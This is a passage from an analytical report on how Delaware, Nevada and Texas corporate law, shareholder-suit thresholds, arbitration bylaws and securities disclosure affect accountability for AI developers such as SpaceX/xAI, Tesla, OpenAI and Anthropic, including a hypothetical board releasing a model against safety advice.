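The justices reversed McCormick's remedy on December 19, 2025. As the Delaware Supreme Court's *In re Tesla, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (2025) explains, a court that cancels a contract must be able to return both sides to where they started, and no court could give Musk back six years of work. The rise in the value of shares he already owned was not payment for that work. McCormick had also blamed the defendants for not proposing a smaller package, but Tornetta had to prove he was entitled to a remedy. The justices restored the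 plan and awarded Tesla $1 in nominal damages. They cut the lawyers' fee to four times the value of their billed hours, a total Tesla had put at about $54.5 million.

Lawyers disagree about how much the reversal changed. Holland & Knight (2025) took it, along with several other 2025 decisions that favored the business judgment rule, as proof that "Delaware is Back." Sherman and Neely (2025), in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Recission of Musk’s 2018 Equity Award*, stressed that the court had left open several of the issues that drove companies away. Their reading is closer to the text of the opinion, in which the justices wrote that they had "varying views" on whether anyone had breached a duty and did not decide whether Musk had been a controlling shareholder. By then, Delaware's legislature had already changed the rule for future cases.

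### SB 21 and conflicted deals

SB 21, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code* (2025), was enacted in March 2025. Under it, a person is a controlling shareholder only if they hold a majority of the votes, have the right to choose a majority of the board, or hold at least a third of the votes along with managerial power that gives them equivalent control. Musk's 21.9% stake in Tesla would have been too small to meet this definition. The OpenAI Foundation appears to meet it because it appoints every director.

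The act also made it easier to protect a controlling shareholder's deal from suits. Before SB 21, defendants who wanted the business judgment rule to apply needed approval from both an independent committee and a majority of the other shareholders. Now either approval is enough, unless the controlling shareholder is buying out everyone else. The committee needs at least two disinterested directors and the power to reject the deal, and it must act in good faith and without gross negligence. A shareholder vote counts only if the voters were informed and not coerced. Without either approval, the defendants can still win by showing the deal was fair.

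SB 21 makes it harder to challenge the members of such a committee. If a listed company's board has found that a director meets the stock exchange's independence rules, courts presume the director is disinterested unless the plaintiff offers "substantial and particularized facts" to the contrary. The act also frees controlling shareholders from damages for breaches of the duty of care and lets shareholders inspect fewer records.

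A Clearway Energy shareholder challenged two parts of the act in *Rutledge v. Clearway*. Delaware's constitution protects the powers of the Court of Chancery, and the shareholder argued that the legislature had unlawfully reduced them by barring the court from awarding damages or other relief when a deal meets the new conditions. The shareholder also objected that the act covered deals made before it passed, except those in litigation by February 17, 2025. Delaware's governor joined the case to defend the act.

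In February 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously upheld both provisions. Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to DGCL Safe Harbor Amendments* (2026) explains that the justices saw the act as changing the standard for reviewing a deal, since the Court of Chancery would still hear the claim. They doubted that investors had a protected right to the old remedies and said the legislature had a legitimate reason to change the law in any case.

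SB 21's protections cover conflicts of interest. They would matter to a model's release only if someone in control stood to gain from the release in a way that other shareholders did not. The act did not change the oversight duty in *Caremark* and *Marchand*.

### Nevada

Nevada limits the liability of directors and officers by statute, so a company does not need a charter clause to protect them. A plaintiff seeking damages must first rebut the presumption that the director or officer acted in good faith, on an informed basis and with a view to the company's interests. The plaintiff must then prove a breach of fiduciary duty that involved fraud, intentional misconduct or a knowing violation of the law. A company can choose stricter liability in its charter, but few would have a reason to.

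This test covers disloyalty as well as carelessness, which is the main difference from Delaware. In *Chur v. Eighth Judicial District Court* (2020), the state's insurance commissioner argued that directors could be liable for gross negligence. The Nevada Supreme Court disagreed, holding that damages against an individual director or officer are available only under the statute (JD Supra, 2020). The court also required proof that the defendant knew the conduct was wrongful. In March 2025, a federal judge applied the test to the chief executive of Airborne Wireless Network. The judge thought a jury might find the executive careless but ruled that carelessness was not enough for liability, according to Allen Matkins' *Unreasonableness Or Carelessness Is Insufficient To Prove Liability In Nevada*.

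Hoggatt and colleagues attribute this liability test to AB 239, a Nevada law of May 2025, but the Nevada Legislature's *An Act relating to business associations*, a 2017 bill, already described it as existing law. AB 239's more important change concerns controlling shareholders, whom it defines as those with the votes to elect a majority of the board. If a disinterested committee approves a controlling shareholder's deal, or the board approves it on the committee's recommendation, a court will presume that the shareholder did not breach its duties. Other shareholders owe no fiduciary duties. Wilson Sonsini notes that even before AB 239, Nevada courts had declined to apply stricter review just because a controlling shareholder had a conflict.

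### Texas

Texas adopted a similar test in 2025 through SB 29. In the Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis* (2025), the bill's sponsor presented it as a way to shield directors from frivolous suits. The test applies automatically to companies with voting shares listed on a national exchange, including SpaceX, and other companies can opt in.

Under the Texas Legislature's *Relating to the formation, governance, and internal management of domestic entities*, courts presume that directors and officers acted in good faith, on an informed basis, in the company's interests and in obedience to the law and the company's governing documents. A plaintiff must rebut at least one of these presumptions and prove a breach that involved fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an *ultra vires* act (one beyond the company's legal powers). The complaint must describe the misconduct in detail,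 which is difficult for a shareholder who has not seen the company's internal records.

The Texas statute may protect directors more than Nevada's. Nevada's limits damages, whereas the Texas statute gives the company and its shareholders no "cause of action" unless they meet the test. Read literally, the Texas wording could also stop a shareholder from asking a court to block a decision before it does harm. Texas courts have had little time to settle the question.

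SB 29 applies the same test to conflicts of interest. A shareholder cannot sue a director or officer of a listed company merely because that person had an interest in a deal. The company can also ask a court to rule in advance that a committee's members are independent, and the ruling will stand unless someone later produces significant new facts. Under the act, Texas directors do not breach any duty by declining to follow another state's law or court decisions, so a plaintiff could not win simply by showing that a board had failed to meet the *Marchand* standard.

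Chatman (2026), in *The SpaceX IPO and the New Frontier of Corporate Governance*, sees a difference in legal philosophy between Delaware and Texas. Delaware judges may strike down an action that the statute allows if they find it inequitable. Texas is more willing to enforce an arrangement if the statute permits it, the company has adopted it and investors have been told about it. Chatman considers this a legitimate choice for investors, but people outside the company who might be harmed by a bad decision never had that choice.

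### A release against the safety team's advice

Suppose a listed developer, organized as an ordinary corporation, tests a new model. Its safety team finds that the model fails the company's threshold for biological weapons because it gives people without scientific training substantial help in making a dangerous pathogen. The board approves the release anyway. A user later makes a pathogen with the model's help, and dozens of people die. The company pays large settlements and loses government contracts, and a shareholder entitled to sue on its behalf demands that the directors and officers cover the company's losses.

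If the directors were merely careless, they would probably owe no damages in any of the three states. Perhaps the safety report was on page 240 of the meeting papers, nobody read that far, and the chief executive never mentioned it. A Delaware court might find gross negligence, but the usual charter clause would protect the directors. The chief executive would be more likely to be held liable, because the clause cannot protect an officer from a claim on the company's behalf. In Nevada and Texas, the chief executive would avoid liability too.

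Now suppose that the head of safety told the board in person that the model had failed and asked for a delay. The directors discussed the request, heard from other staff who thought the test exaggerated the danger, and approved the release because a rival was about to launch. In all three states, their decision would probably count as a business judgment, provided that the release was lawful and they had no conflict of interest. Delaware's oversight duty requires directors to respond to a warning in good faith, but not necessarily to follow it. Many people would still find the decision worse than carelessness, since the directors knew that lives might be at risk.

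The outcome might differ between states if the directors had refused to consider the warning at all. If the head of safety had asked to speak at three meetings and the chairman, with the board's agreement, had kept the subject off the agenda each time, a Delaware plaintiff could argue that the directors had consciously ignored a danger central to the business. That would be bad faith, which no charter clause could excuse. In Nevada or Texas, the plaintiff would have to persuade the court that the refusal was also intentional misconduct. A court might accept this, since Delaware too requires proof that directors knew they were neglecting their duty. The difference between the states is probably smaller than it appears from their statutes, but a Delaware plaintiff would have more precedents to rely on.

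Delaware, Nevada and Texas treat directors who knowingly break the law similarly. Suppose the threshold was part of the safety framework that SB 53 obliges the company to follow, and the company's lawyers told the directors that the release would break the law. The directors could then be liable in any of the three states. In Delaware, they could not defend themselves by arguing that they expected the release to earn far more than the maximum penalty.

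The board could avoid much of this risk by weakening the framework before releasing the model and publishing its reasons, as SB 53 allows. The release would then no longer breach the framework, and the directors could again rely on the business judgment rule, even though the model would be just as dangerous.

The states' laws would differ most clearly in a case involving a conflict of interest. Suppose a controlling shareholder, who was also a director, had pushed for the release because another of his companies needed the model to win a contract. In Delaware, he might have to prove that the decision was fair unless a disinterested committee or the other shareholders had approved it. In Nevada and Texas, the plaintiff would generally have to prove something close to deliberate wrongdoing to recover damages from him as a director.

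The table gives the likely result of a damages claim brought on the company's behalf, assuming the Delaware company has the usual charter clause.

| What happened | Delaware | Nevada | Texas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Directors carelessly overlooked the report | Directors not liable; a grossly negligent chief executive could be | No one liable | No one liable |
| Directors considered the warning and lawfully released the model | Not liable | Not liable | Not liable |
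| Directors deliberately refused to consider repeated warnings | Possibly liable for bad faith | Liable only if this was intentional misconduct | Liable only if this was intentional misconduct, alleged in detail |
| Directors knowingly broke the law | Liable | Liable | Liable |
| A controlling shareholder who was also a director pushed the release for private gain | May have to prove fairness, unless a committee or shareholder vote approved it | Plaintiff must prove intentional misconduct, fraud or knowing illegality | Much the same as Nevada |

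The victims' families would receive nothing from any of these claims, because the damages would go to the company. The families would have to sue the developer under injury law instead.

### Can the oversight duty police AI safety?

*Marchand* gives some support to the idea that it can. A company whose main product is AI models depends on their safety much as Blue Bell depended on clean ice cream, so a court could easily call AI safety mission critical. The Court of Chancery reasoned this way about Boeing after two 737 Max crashes killed 346 people. In 2021 it allowed shareholders to sue the directors. The shareholders alleged that the board had no committee on airplane safety and did not ask for regular reports on it. The case settled for $237.5 million.

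Safety laws could make such claims stronger. Oversight suits do best when a company has broken a specific legal rule. A suit over Facebook's handling of user data, for example, relied on the company's violation of a federal privacy order. It was one of the few oversight cases to reach trial, and it settled on the second day of trial, in July 2025. Until recently, few such rules applied to AI developers, but SB 53 now provides some. It also requires that directors receive safety employees' concerns every quarter, so directors will find it harder to claim that nobody told them.

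Even so, most oversight claims fail, usually before the plaintiff can question a single director under oath. The SolarWinds case is a discouraging precedent for using the duty to promote AI safety. Hackers had put malicious code into the company's software, which thousands of businesses and government agencies then installed. The plaintiffs alleged that the board had gone more than two years without hearing a report on cybersecurity. The Court of Chancery accepted that cybersecurity was critical to the company but dismissed the suit in 2022. The directors had assigned the subject to committees, and the plaintiffs had not shown that the company broke the law or that the directors acted in bad faith, which requires more than poor oversight.

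Large AI developers already have safety teams, written frameworks and, in some cases, board committees. A plaintiff would therefore struggle to show that their directors made no effort to oversee safety, as was alleged of Blue Bell's directors. A developer could have a weak system that missed a serious danger and still satisfy Delaware law.

Courts also measure the harm from a breach of this duty by what the company lost. In the Boeing case, insurers paid the settlement, and the money went to Boeing. If a model caused deaths that nobody could trace to its developer, the company might suffer no loss, and the shareholders would have nothing to claim. The same would be true if a dangerous release earned the company more than it cost. In the worst disasters, the damage could far exceed both the company's assets and anything its directors could pay.

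The oversight duty does more to get warnings to the board than to determine how the board responds. Directors who want to avoid liability have good reason to set up a safety committee, insist on hearing about failed tests and keep a record of their discussions. A chief executive would then find it harder to hide a dangerous result from them. But the same record would help protect the directors if they listened carefully to the safety team and then released the model anyway.

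## Who can sue, in which court and on what terms

Directors who breach a duty pay nothing unless someone with the right to sue brings a claim. Since a board rarely sues its own members, enforcement usually depends on shareholders. In Delaware, an investor with a single share can try to sue on the company's behalf. Texas lets a listed company require a minimum stake for such suits, set as high as 3% of its stock. SpaceX, the parent of xAI, chose the full 3%, which was worth about $53 billion when SpaceX went public in June 2026.

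### Derivative suits, direct suits and class actions

The kind of suit a shareholder can bring depends on who suffered the harm. If SpaceX's directors let Musk buy its AI chips at half price for another of his companies, SpaceX would suffer the loss. A shareholder could bring a derivative suit on the company's behalf, and any damages would go to the company. A shareholder's claim over the reckless release of a dangerous model would also be derivative.

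Because the claim belongs to the company, the board gets the first chance to decide whether to pursue it. In Delaware, the plaintiff must either ask the directors to sue or show that at least half of them could not consider the request impartially. In Texas, the plaintiff must always ask first, in writing, and the court must dismiss the suit if independent directors decide in good faith, after a reasonable inquiry, that it would not serve the company. Both states require the plaintiff to have owned shares when the wrong took place.

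A shareholder can bring a direct suit over harm to shareholders themselves, such as being misled by the board before a vote, and any damages go to the shareholders.

Federal securities law also lets investors sue over false statements. Under the Securities Act of 1933, a company is liable for an important false statement in the document that registers its shares for sale, even if nobody meant to deceive. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 covers fraud more broadly, but the investor must prove that the speaker made the false statement knowingly or recklessly.

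Investors usually bring securities claims as class actions, in which one of them sues for everyone in the same position. Suppose SpaceX's stock fell by 20% after the company admitted it had lied about a safety test. Someone who had bought 100 shares at the IPO price of $135 would lose $2,700, far less than the cost of a lawyer and an expert witness. But a lawyer might take the case for a million such investors together.

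### SpaceX's purchase of xAI and Musk's control

SpaceX acquired xAI on February 2, 2026. xAI had bought X, the social network, in March 2025. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) treats both deals as transactions between companies under common control, because Musk controlled all three.

The filing also shows how Musk keeps control of the combined company. He owns about 46% of the shares but had 82.4% of the votes after the IPO, because most of his stock is in super-voting Class B shares. Some news reports give the figure as 85.1%, but that dates from before the offering and includes options he had not yet exercised. Class B holders alone elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, which would be five on a board of nine. All shareholders vote on the remaining seats, and Musk's majority decides those too. Only Class B holders can remove him as chief executive or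 chairman, so in practice he cannot be removed without his own votes.

Nasdaq normally requires a listed company to have a majority of independent directors, but it exempts companies with a controlling shareholder. SpaceX plans to use some of these exemptions and does not expect its committees on pay and board nominations to be fully independent.

SpaceX's charter also lets Musk own businesses that compete with it. Directors need not offer SpaceX a business opportunity unless it came to them solely through their role at the company. If Musk founded another AI developer, a SpaceX shareholder would struggle to argue that he had taken an opportunity that belonged to SpaceX.

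### The 3% threshold

SB 29, the Texas law on directors' liability, also lets companies require shareholders to own a minimum stake before bringing a derivative suit. According to the law firm Sidley, the minimum can be as high as 3% for listed companies and for other companies that opt in and have more than 500 shareholders. Shareholders can combine their holdings to reach it.

SpaceX expected to have about 13.08 billion shares after the IPO. At $135 each, the company was worth about $1.77 trillion, and the 3% needed to bring a suit came to 392 million shares, or about $53 billion. SpaceX was offering only 556 million shares to the public, so the buyers of 71% of them would have had to act together to sue. The dollar amount rises with the share price, and at the peak of $225.64 on June 16, 2026 (National Law Review, 2026), it was about $89 billion.

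A group of pension officials thought it "likely that only Mr. Musk himself" could meet the ownership requirement, according to Deminor's *How SpaceX's IPO Locks the Courthouse Door on Shareholders*. Deminor funds shareholder suits, so it has a financial interest in the question. SpaceX's filing shows one other holder above the threshold, a group of funds run by Antonio Gracias, with about 3.8% of the shares. But Gracias is a SpaceX director, so he would be a defendant in many of the suits his funds could bring.

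The threshold applies throughout a case because the bylaw covers anyone who would "institute or maintain" a derivative suit. If a group of investors started with 3.1% and one of them sold, the rest could lose the case for that reason alone.

Delaware sets no minimum shareholding for derivative suits, and Tornetta owned nine Tesla shares when he sued over Musk's pay. Delaware courts screen these suits by what the complaint alleges, and they dismiss many of them because the plaintiff has not shown that the board was too compromised to decide for itself whether to sue. A small shareholder with strong evidence can pass that test, but a SpaceX shareholder who falls short of the 3% minimum cannot bring a derivative suit, however strong the evidence.

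The 3% ownership threshold would probably prevent a challenge to the xAI purchase. If SpaceX paid too much, the company bore the loss, so the claim would ordinarily be derivative. People who bought in the IPO could not bring it, because they did not own shares in February. Employees and early investors did, but together they would need to hold 3% of the shares.

### *Gusinsky v. Reynolds*

A federal court has upheld Texas's stock ownership threshold for shareholder derivative suits in a case involving Southwest Airlines, a Texas corporation. Foley & Lardner's *Gusinsky v. Reynolds and What SB 29 Means for Texas Corporate Law* recounts that Southwest dropped its "Bags Fly Free" policy after a campaign by the activist investor Elliott Investment Management. Vladimir Gusinsky owned 100 of Southwest's roughly 491 million shares. He sent the board a formal complaint in April 2025, according to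 Jones Day's *Federal Court Upholds Texas's Stock Ownership Threshold for Shareholder Derivative Claims* (2026). SB 29 became law the next month, and Southwest amended its bylaws to require 3% ownership for derivative suits.

Gusinsky sued on the company's behalf anyway. He would have needed about 14.7 million shares to meet the threshold. On March 17, 2026, Judge Kinkeade ruled that the threshold barred his claims "as a matter of law," as Gibson Dunn's *Federal Court Enforces Texas SB 29 To Bar Derivative Suits* (2026) reports. The judge dismissed the case with prejudice, so Gusinsky cannot file it again.

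The ruling helps SpaceX, which Gibson Dunn advised on its IPO, but a federal trial judge's reading of Texas law does not bind the Texas courts, and SpaceX tells investors to expect further challenges. Gusinsky was also an easy plaintiff to turn away, having owned only 0.00002% of the stock and challenged a pricing decision. A pension fund that owned $5 billion of SpaceX and had evidence of self-dealing would be a more sympathetic plaintiff. But the threshold has no exception for serious claims, so a judge who wanted to let the fund sue would need another legal ground, such as the state constitution.

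### Courts, juries and arbitration at SpaceX

SpaceX's bylaws also restrict where shareholders can bring the suits that remain. A forum clause requires them to sue in the Texas Business Court in Houston, part of a court system that began hearing cases in 2024. The clause covers derivative suits, other claims about directors' duties, and claims under state and federal securities law, including those against the banks that underwrote the IPO. The bylaws would not stop a member of the public injured by Grok, xAI's chatbot, from suing elsewhere.

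Shareholders also give up any right to a jury, as SB 29 allows. In a dispute over directors' duties, this leaves them no worse off than in Delaware, where the Court of Chancery has no juries either. They lose more in a securities case, which a jury might otherwise decide.

Each shareholder must also sue separately. This class-action waiver applies in every court and in arbitration, although SpaceX can choose to combine cases.

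Arbitration, in which private arbitrators decide a dispute instead of a judge, is a fallback. Suppose an investor accuses SpaceX's executives of lying about Grok's safety tests after the IPO. Her claim falls under the Exchange Act, and Congress gave federal courts exclusive power to hear such claims. It would then proceed as follows:

1. She sues in federal court, and SpaceX asks the judge to send the case to the Texas Business Court. SpaceX believes that shareholders can waive their right to a federal court, but it concedes that this position is untested.
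2. If the judge refuses, and no further appeal is possible, the claim goes to arbitration in Houston under the rules of the International Chamber of Commerce. She cannot go straight to arbitration unless SpaceX agrees.
3. If a court finds that it cannot order arbitration, the claim goes to the federal court in Houston. If that court lacks jurisdiction, the claim goes to the state courts of Harris County, Texas.

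The parties could spend years on these steps before anyone considered whether the executives had lied.

Mohsen Manesh, a law professor at the University of Oregon, thinks SpaceX's lawyers expected fraud claims to end up in arbitration. In Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* (2026), he argues that the purpose is to get rid of class actions. The Federal Arbitration Act, which requires courts to enforce most arbitration agreements, strongly protects a class-action waiver inside one, but it does not protect a waiver that applies in court. Claims over false statements in the IPO documents would stay in the Business Court, so a shareholder there could argue that the waiver is unfair under state contract law, or that it violates the federal ban on signing away rights under the securities laws.

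The arbitration rules would discourage many small investors. One arbitrator hears claims of up to $5 million, and three hear larger ones. If shareholders file more than three similar claims within three years, all but the first must wait. Each shareholder then splits the arbitration fees equally with SpaceX and recovers them only by winning on every claim. An investor whose claim is frivolous must pay SpaceX's legal costs. Any later court filings are to be sealed as far as the law allows, so other investors might learn little from the result.

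SpaceX's bylaws provide for the Texas Business Court to review an arbitration award much as an appeals court would review a judgment. This review may not be available in practice, which would support a critic quoted by Fortune (2026) who objected that arbitration removes the right to appeal. The US Supreme Court has held that parties cannot add this kind of review under the Federal Arbitration Act. SpaceX chose Texas's arbitration statute, which permits it, but Manesh considers it an open question which statute a court would apply.

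The table compares SpaceX's terms with the usual position at a listed Delaware company.

| Claim | Example | At SpaceX | At a typical Delaware company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Derivative suit | Directors let Musk buy company chips too cheaply | Holders of 3%, in the Texas Business Court, without a jury | Anyone who owned a share at the time, usually in the Court of Chancery, without a jury |
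| Direct suit over directors' duties | The board misleads shareholders before a vote | Any affected shareholder, but only individually, in the Texas Business Court | Any affected shareholder, often for a whole class, usually in the Court of Chancery |
| Securities Act claim | The IPO documents contain a false statement about a model | Individually, in the Texas Business Court | Often as a class, in state or federal court; many companies require federal court |
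| Exchange Act claim | Executives later lie about safety tests | Individually, in the Texas Business Court or, more probably, in arbitration | Often as a class, in federal court |

No court had ruled on SpaceX's terms in any significant case by autumn 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX's Novel Shareholder Dispute-Resolution Bylaws Could Have Far-Reaching Implications*. Shareholders cannot easily avoid the terms by arguing that they never agreed to them, because courts generally treat buying stock as consent to the company's bylaws, whether or not the buyer has read them.

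### Why Delaware forbids what Texas allows

Until recently, SpaceX would have struggled to go public with a clause requiring shareholders to arbitrate, whichever state it was incorporated in. A company cannot complete an IPO until its registration statement takes effect, and it normally asks the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to set the date. For decades, SEC staff refused to do so for companies with such clauses. A lawyer writing for Consumer Finance Monitor recalls that about thirty years ago the staff made one of his clients, a savings institution, remove an arbitration clause before it could sell shares.

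In September 2025 the SEC announced that it would no longer hold up a company's registration because the company requires investors to arbitrate their claims. It said that the Federal Arbitration Act generally requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements unless Congress has clearly said otherwise, and that its own job was to ensure that companies disclosed such clauses to investors. It did not decide whether any particular clause was valid, which depends on the courts and on the law of the company's domicile.

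Delaware law prevents its corporations from requiring shareholders to arbitrate their claims, as SpaceX does. Under section 115 of the state's corporate statute, a company may require shareholders to bring internal-affairs claims in Delaware's courts, but it may not bar them from those courts. In 2025 the legislature also limited companies' power to restrict where shareholders bring other claims, including those under federal securities law. Neither provision uses the word "arbitration," but Consumer Finance Monitor notes that the legislative history shows lawmakers intended to prevent it.

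Delaware lets companies choose among public courts. In *Salzberg v. Sciabacucchi* (2020), its Supreme Court allowed them to require that Securities Act claims be filed in federal court. The state has an interest in keeping disputes in public courts because private arbitration adds nothing to the body of precedent that attracts companies. Texas is still building its reputation and has more to gain by offering boards terms that Delaware refuses.

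The ban therefore applies to Anthropic, as a Delaware corporation. It might not survive a legal challenge, because the Federal Arbitration Act overrides state laws that single out arbitration agreements. Manesh offers a new defense of the ban, arguing that the state is a party to every charter it grants and has never agreed to arbitration, so there is no agreement for the federal law to protect. No court appears to have adopted this theory.

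Few companies have followed SpaceX so far. Manesh knew of only one other public company that had adopted an arbitration bylaw since the SEC changed its policy, Zion Oil & Gas, which had also moved to Texas. CalPERS, a large California public pension fund, is among the investors that oppose SpaceX's terms.

### The Tesla suits over xAI

Tesla shareholders' attempts to sue Musk over xAI show how a change of domicile can affect claims about past conduct. Musk founded xAI in 2023 while running Tesla, which also develops AI. On April 17, 2024, Tesla announced that it would ask shareholders to approve moving its domicile to Texas, along with a bylaw requiring derivative suits to be filed in Texas courts. Shareholders filed three derivative suits in Delaware before the vote.

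Two of the three suits concerned xAI. Rhode Island's public pension fund alleged that Musk had taken a business opportunity that belonged to Tesla when he founded xAI, and that he had hired Tesla employees to work there. The Cleveland Bakers and Teamsters Pension Fund and two individual investors alleged that he had also diverted microchips from Tesla to X and xAI, and used Tesla's data to develop xAI's technology. The plaintiffs in both suits accused Tesla's directors of oversight failures. The third suit concerned insider trading. The Cleveland fund filed on June 13, 2024, and later that day holders of 63% of Tesla's shares approved the move and the new bylaw.

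The Court of Chancery dismissed all three suits on April 13, 2026, in *In re Tesla, Inc. Derivative Litigation*, which is separate from the pay case of the same name. Vice Chancellor David ruled that the shareholders had no permanent right to a Delaware court, because investors buy stock knowing that the bylaws can change. The timing helped Tesla, because it had announced the bylaw before anyone sued and the bylaw took effect before the defendants appeared in court. Tesla's side accepted that a company might not be able to do the same after both parties had spent time and money on a case.

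Section 115 did not help the shareholders because Tesla was no longer a Delaware corporation when it adopted the bylaw. They also complained that Texas's rules would be less favorable to them. David cited *Maffei* in declining to compare the two states' laws, and saw no reason to doubt that Texas courts would give the shareholders a fair hearing.

No court has yet decided whether Musk diverted Tesla's AI resources to xAI. The dismissal concerned only where the shareholders could sue, so they remain free to refile in Texas. Tesla has conceded that Delaware law would still govern the merits of claims about conduct before the move. But in May 2025 Tesla adopted SB 29's 3% ownership threshold for suing, and none of these plaintiffs is likely to own that much of the company. They could argue that Delaware's rules on who can sue should also apply to the old claims. If they lost that argument, hardly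 any shareholder could enforce the duties Musk owed under Delaware law before the move.

A merger could create another obstacle. SpaceX and Tesla are discussing a combination worth about $3.5 trillion, according to The Korea Times' *Musk's public endorsement of SpaceX-Tesla deal may throw a wrench in talks* (2026). If SpaceX bought Tesla, it would normally gain control of Tesla's legal claims, including any against Musk. Former Tesla investors might pursue those claims as SpaceX shareholders, but they would probably have to meet SpaceX's threshold for suing.

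Tesla and SpaceX have each set up a committee of directors to negotiate without Musk. Tesla's three members are Robyn Denholm, Kathleen Wilson-Thompson and Jack Hartung, according to Singh's *SpaceX, Tesla set up teams of directors to negotiate possible merger*. Denholm and Wilson-Thompson were defendants in the xAI suits. A shareholder challenging the deal would certainly raise this, although being sued does not prove that a director is biased.

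Tesla's last big purchase of a company tied to Musk led to years of litigation. Shareholders sued over the 2016 acquisition of SolarCity, a struggling solar company in which he owned about 22%. Tesla's directors settled for $60 million, and the courts eventually upheld the deal. Eric Talley, a law professor at Columbia, told The Korea Times that Tesla's Texas domicile could make the outcome of a new challenge harder to predict.

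### Whether the restrictions are justified

Supporters of these restrictions argue that lawyers, rather than shareholders, drive many suits. A lawyer can find a client with a few shares, sue after any bad news and collect a fee when the company settles to avoid the cost of a trial. The other shareholders pay for it. The D&O Diary, a blog about insurance for directors and officers, describes a surge in suits objecting to mergers. It also describes how companies had to fight the same IPO claims in state and federal courts at once, especially after a 2018 Supreme Court ruling.

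A forum clause prevents duplicate suits and takes little from shareholders if the chosen court is fair. The 3% threshold is harder to justify. At a listed company worth $200 million, it comes to $6 million, which a single fund might own. At SpaceX, it excludes a pension fund with a $10 billion stake. Texas could discourage nuisance suits with a fixed dollar amount instead, and its statute on shareholder proposals already uses $1 million as an alternative to 3%.

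An article in The Texas Lawbook defends the threshold on the grounds that small investors can combine their holdings and can propose a lower figure than the one the board chose. This is reasonable at a company like Southwest, where no one has a majority of the votes, but at SpaceX, Musk could defeat any such proposal alone.

Boards also want to know in advance which court will hear a dispute and what rules it will apply. SpaceX's terms may eventually provide that certainty, but they are untested. Lawyers interviewed for *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily* (Jarvis, 2026) expected a court challenge and thought the company might face an impractical number of separate arbitrations. A class settlement ends the claims of everyone in the class who does not opt out, whereas an arbitration award binds only the investor who brought the case. SpaceX could therefore win one arbitration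 over an allegedly false statement and still have to defend many more over the same statement.

The main objection to the threshold is that it removes the right to sue where shareholders need it most. SpaceX's public investors cannot vote out the board, so they depend on the courts to stop Musk from favoring his other businesses. Yet the only holders listed in SpaceX's filing with enough stock to bring a derivative suit are Musk and a fellow director's funds.

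Defenders of these terms can argue that SpaceX disclosed them before the IPO, so investors who disliked them could stay away or offer a lower price. Individual investors can still sue for fraud, and the SEC can still enforce the securities laws. The disclosure argument is more reasonable for a professional fund manager who read the filing than for someone whose retirement savings are in an index fund that buys the stock automatically.

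The SEC also recovers much less money than private suits do. In 2024 investors received $3.7 billion from securities class-action settlements and $345 million through SEC enforcement, according to Labaton Keller Sucharow's *SpaceX's IPO Asks Investors to Surrender More Than They Realize*. The firm represents shareholders in such cases, and companies sometimes settle weak claims, so the comparison probably overstates what private suits achieve. But the SEC would still have to do far more than it does now to replace private suits.

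SEC enforcement is also a poor substitute for derivative suits, because it mostly concerns what a company tells investors. Suppose SpaceX's directors deliberately ignored repeated warnings about an xAI model but never said anything false about it. The SEC might have no case. The claim against the directors would belong to SpaceX, and if the board chose not to pursue it, only shareholders with at least 3% of the company's shares could do so.

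## What shareholders and the public can find out and propose

A shareholder who wants to sue over a dangerous release has to show what the directors knew, and most of the evidence is inside the company. State registers, which anyone can search, hold little more than a company's founding papers. Securities filings contain far more, but federal rules require them mainly from companies with publicly traded shares. The right to inspect internal records depends heavily on domicile. The right to put a proposal to a shareholder vote may also come to depend on domicile if the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) carries out its plan to leave the rules on proposals to the states.

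### What a private developer can keep to itself

Anyone can order a copy of OpenAI's charter from Delaware and see which classes of stock the company may issue and what rights each carries. The company's annual franchise tax report names its directors. Nevada and Texas collect similar lists of directors and officers. Apart from the reports that some benefit corporations must make, none of the three states makes a private company publish its accounts, its shareholders' names, its board minutes or its safety tests. A private developer that moved from one of these states to another would reveal about as much as before. Most of its duties to publish safety information come from laws such as California's SB 53.

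A company can grow very large without listing its shares. Federal law generally requires it to start reporting once it has more than $10 million in assets and either 2,000 shareholders or 500 who do not qualify as wealthy or professional investors. Employees who received their shares as pay do not count.

Federal law no longer does much to identify the owners of private companies either. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required many companies to file confidential reports with the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network naming their beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control them. In March 2025 the agency exempted every company formed in the United States. Foreign companies that register to do business in a state still have to report, but they don't have to name American owners. The exemption made little difference to the leading AI developers, because the act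 had never covered companies with more than 20 full-time American employees and $5 million in revenue.

### What a stock listing adds

Since listing in November 2026, Anthropic has had to publish audited annual accounts and quarterly results, and promptly disclose major events. It must also describe its main risks, its executives' pay and its dealings with insiders. Anyone who acquires more than 5% of a listed company's voting stock must disclose the stake.

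Securities disclosure rules cover what matters to investors, which may differ from what matters to the public. A failed safety test could be important to both if it threatened sales or exposed the company to lawsuits. But securities law has no general requirement to publish failed tests. A company can usually stay silent about an important fact unless a rule requires disclosure or the silence makes another statement misleading.

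A dispute over SpaceX's IPO shows how much room companies have to decide what to disclose. On June 16, 2026, four days after the shares began trading, SOC Investment Group, which advises union-affiliated pension funds, complained to the SEC that SpaceX had left out important facts about xAI. According to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026), most of xAI's co-founders left between February, when SpaceX bought the company, and late March. Musk wrote on social media in March that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up." SOC found no mention of the departures or the rebuilding in the registration statement that SpaceX amended on June 3.

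SpaceX had disclosed the purchase and warned that combining businesses is complex and costly, and that it was still changing personnel and reorganizing its AI work. Investors could also read about the departures in the news and see Musk's post, which would make it harder to prove that the omission misled them. But investors learn much less from a general warning about personnel changes than from the fact that most of the founders have left. The value of an AI laboratory depends heavily on its researchers, so SOC had good reason to want the departures in the filing.

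SOC's accounting complaint seems weaker. SOC argued that the departures might have called for an impairment test, which checks whether assets have lost so much value that the company must record a loss. The deal valued xAI at $250 billion, but because Musk controlled both companies, SpaceX would normally have recorded xAI's assets at their existing book value instead of the purchase price. SpaceX may therefore have had much less to write down.

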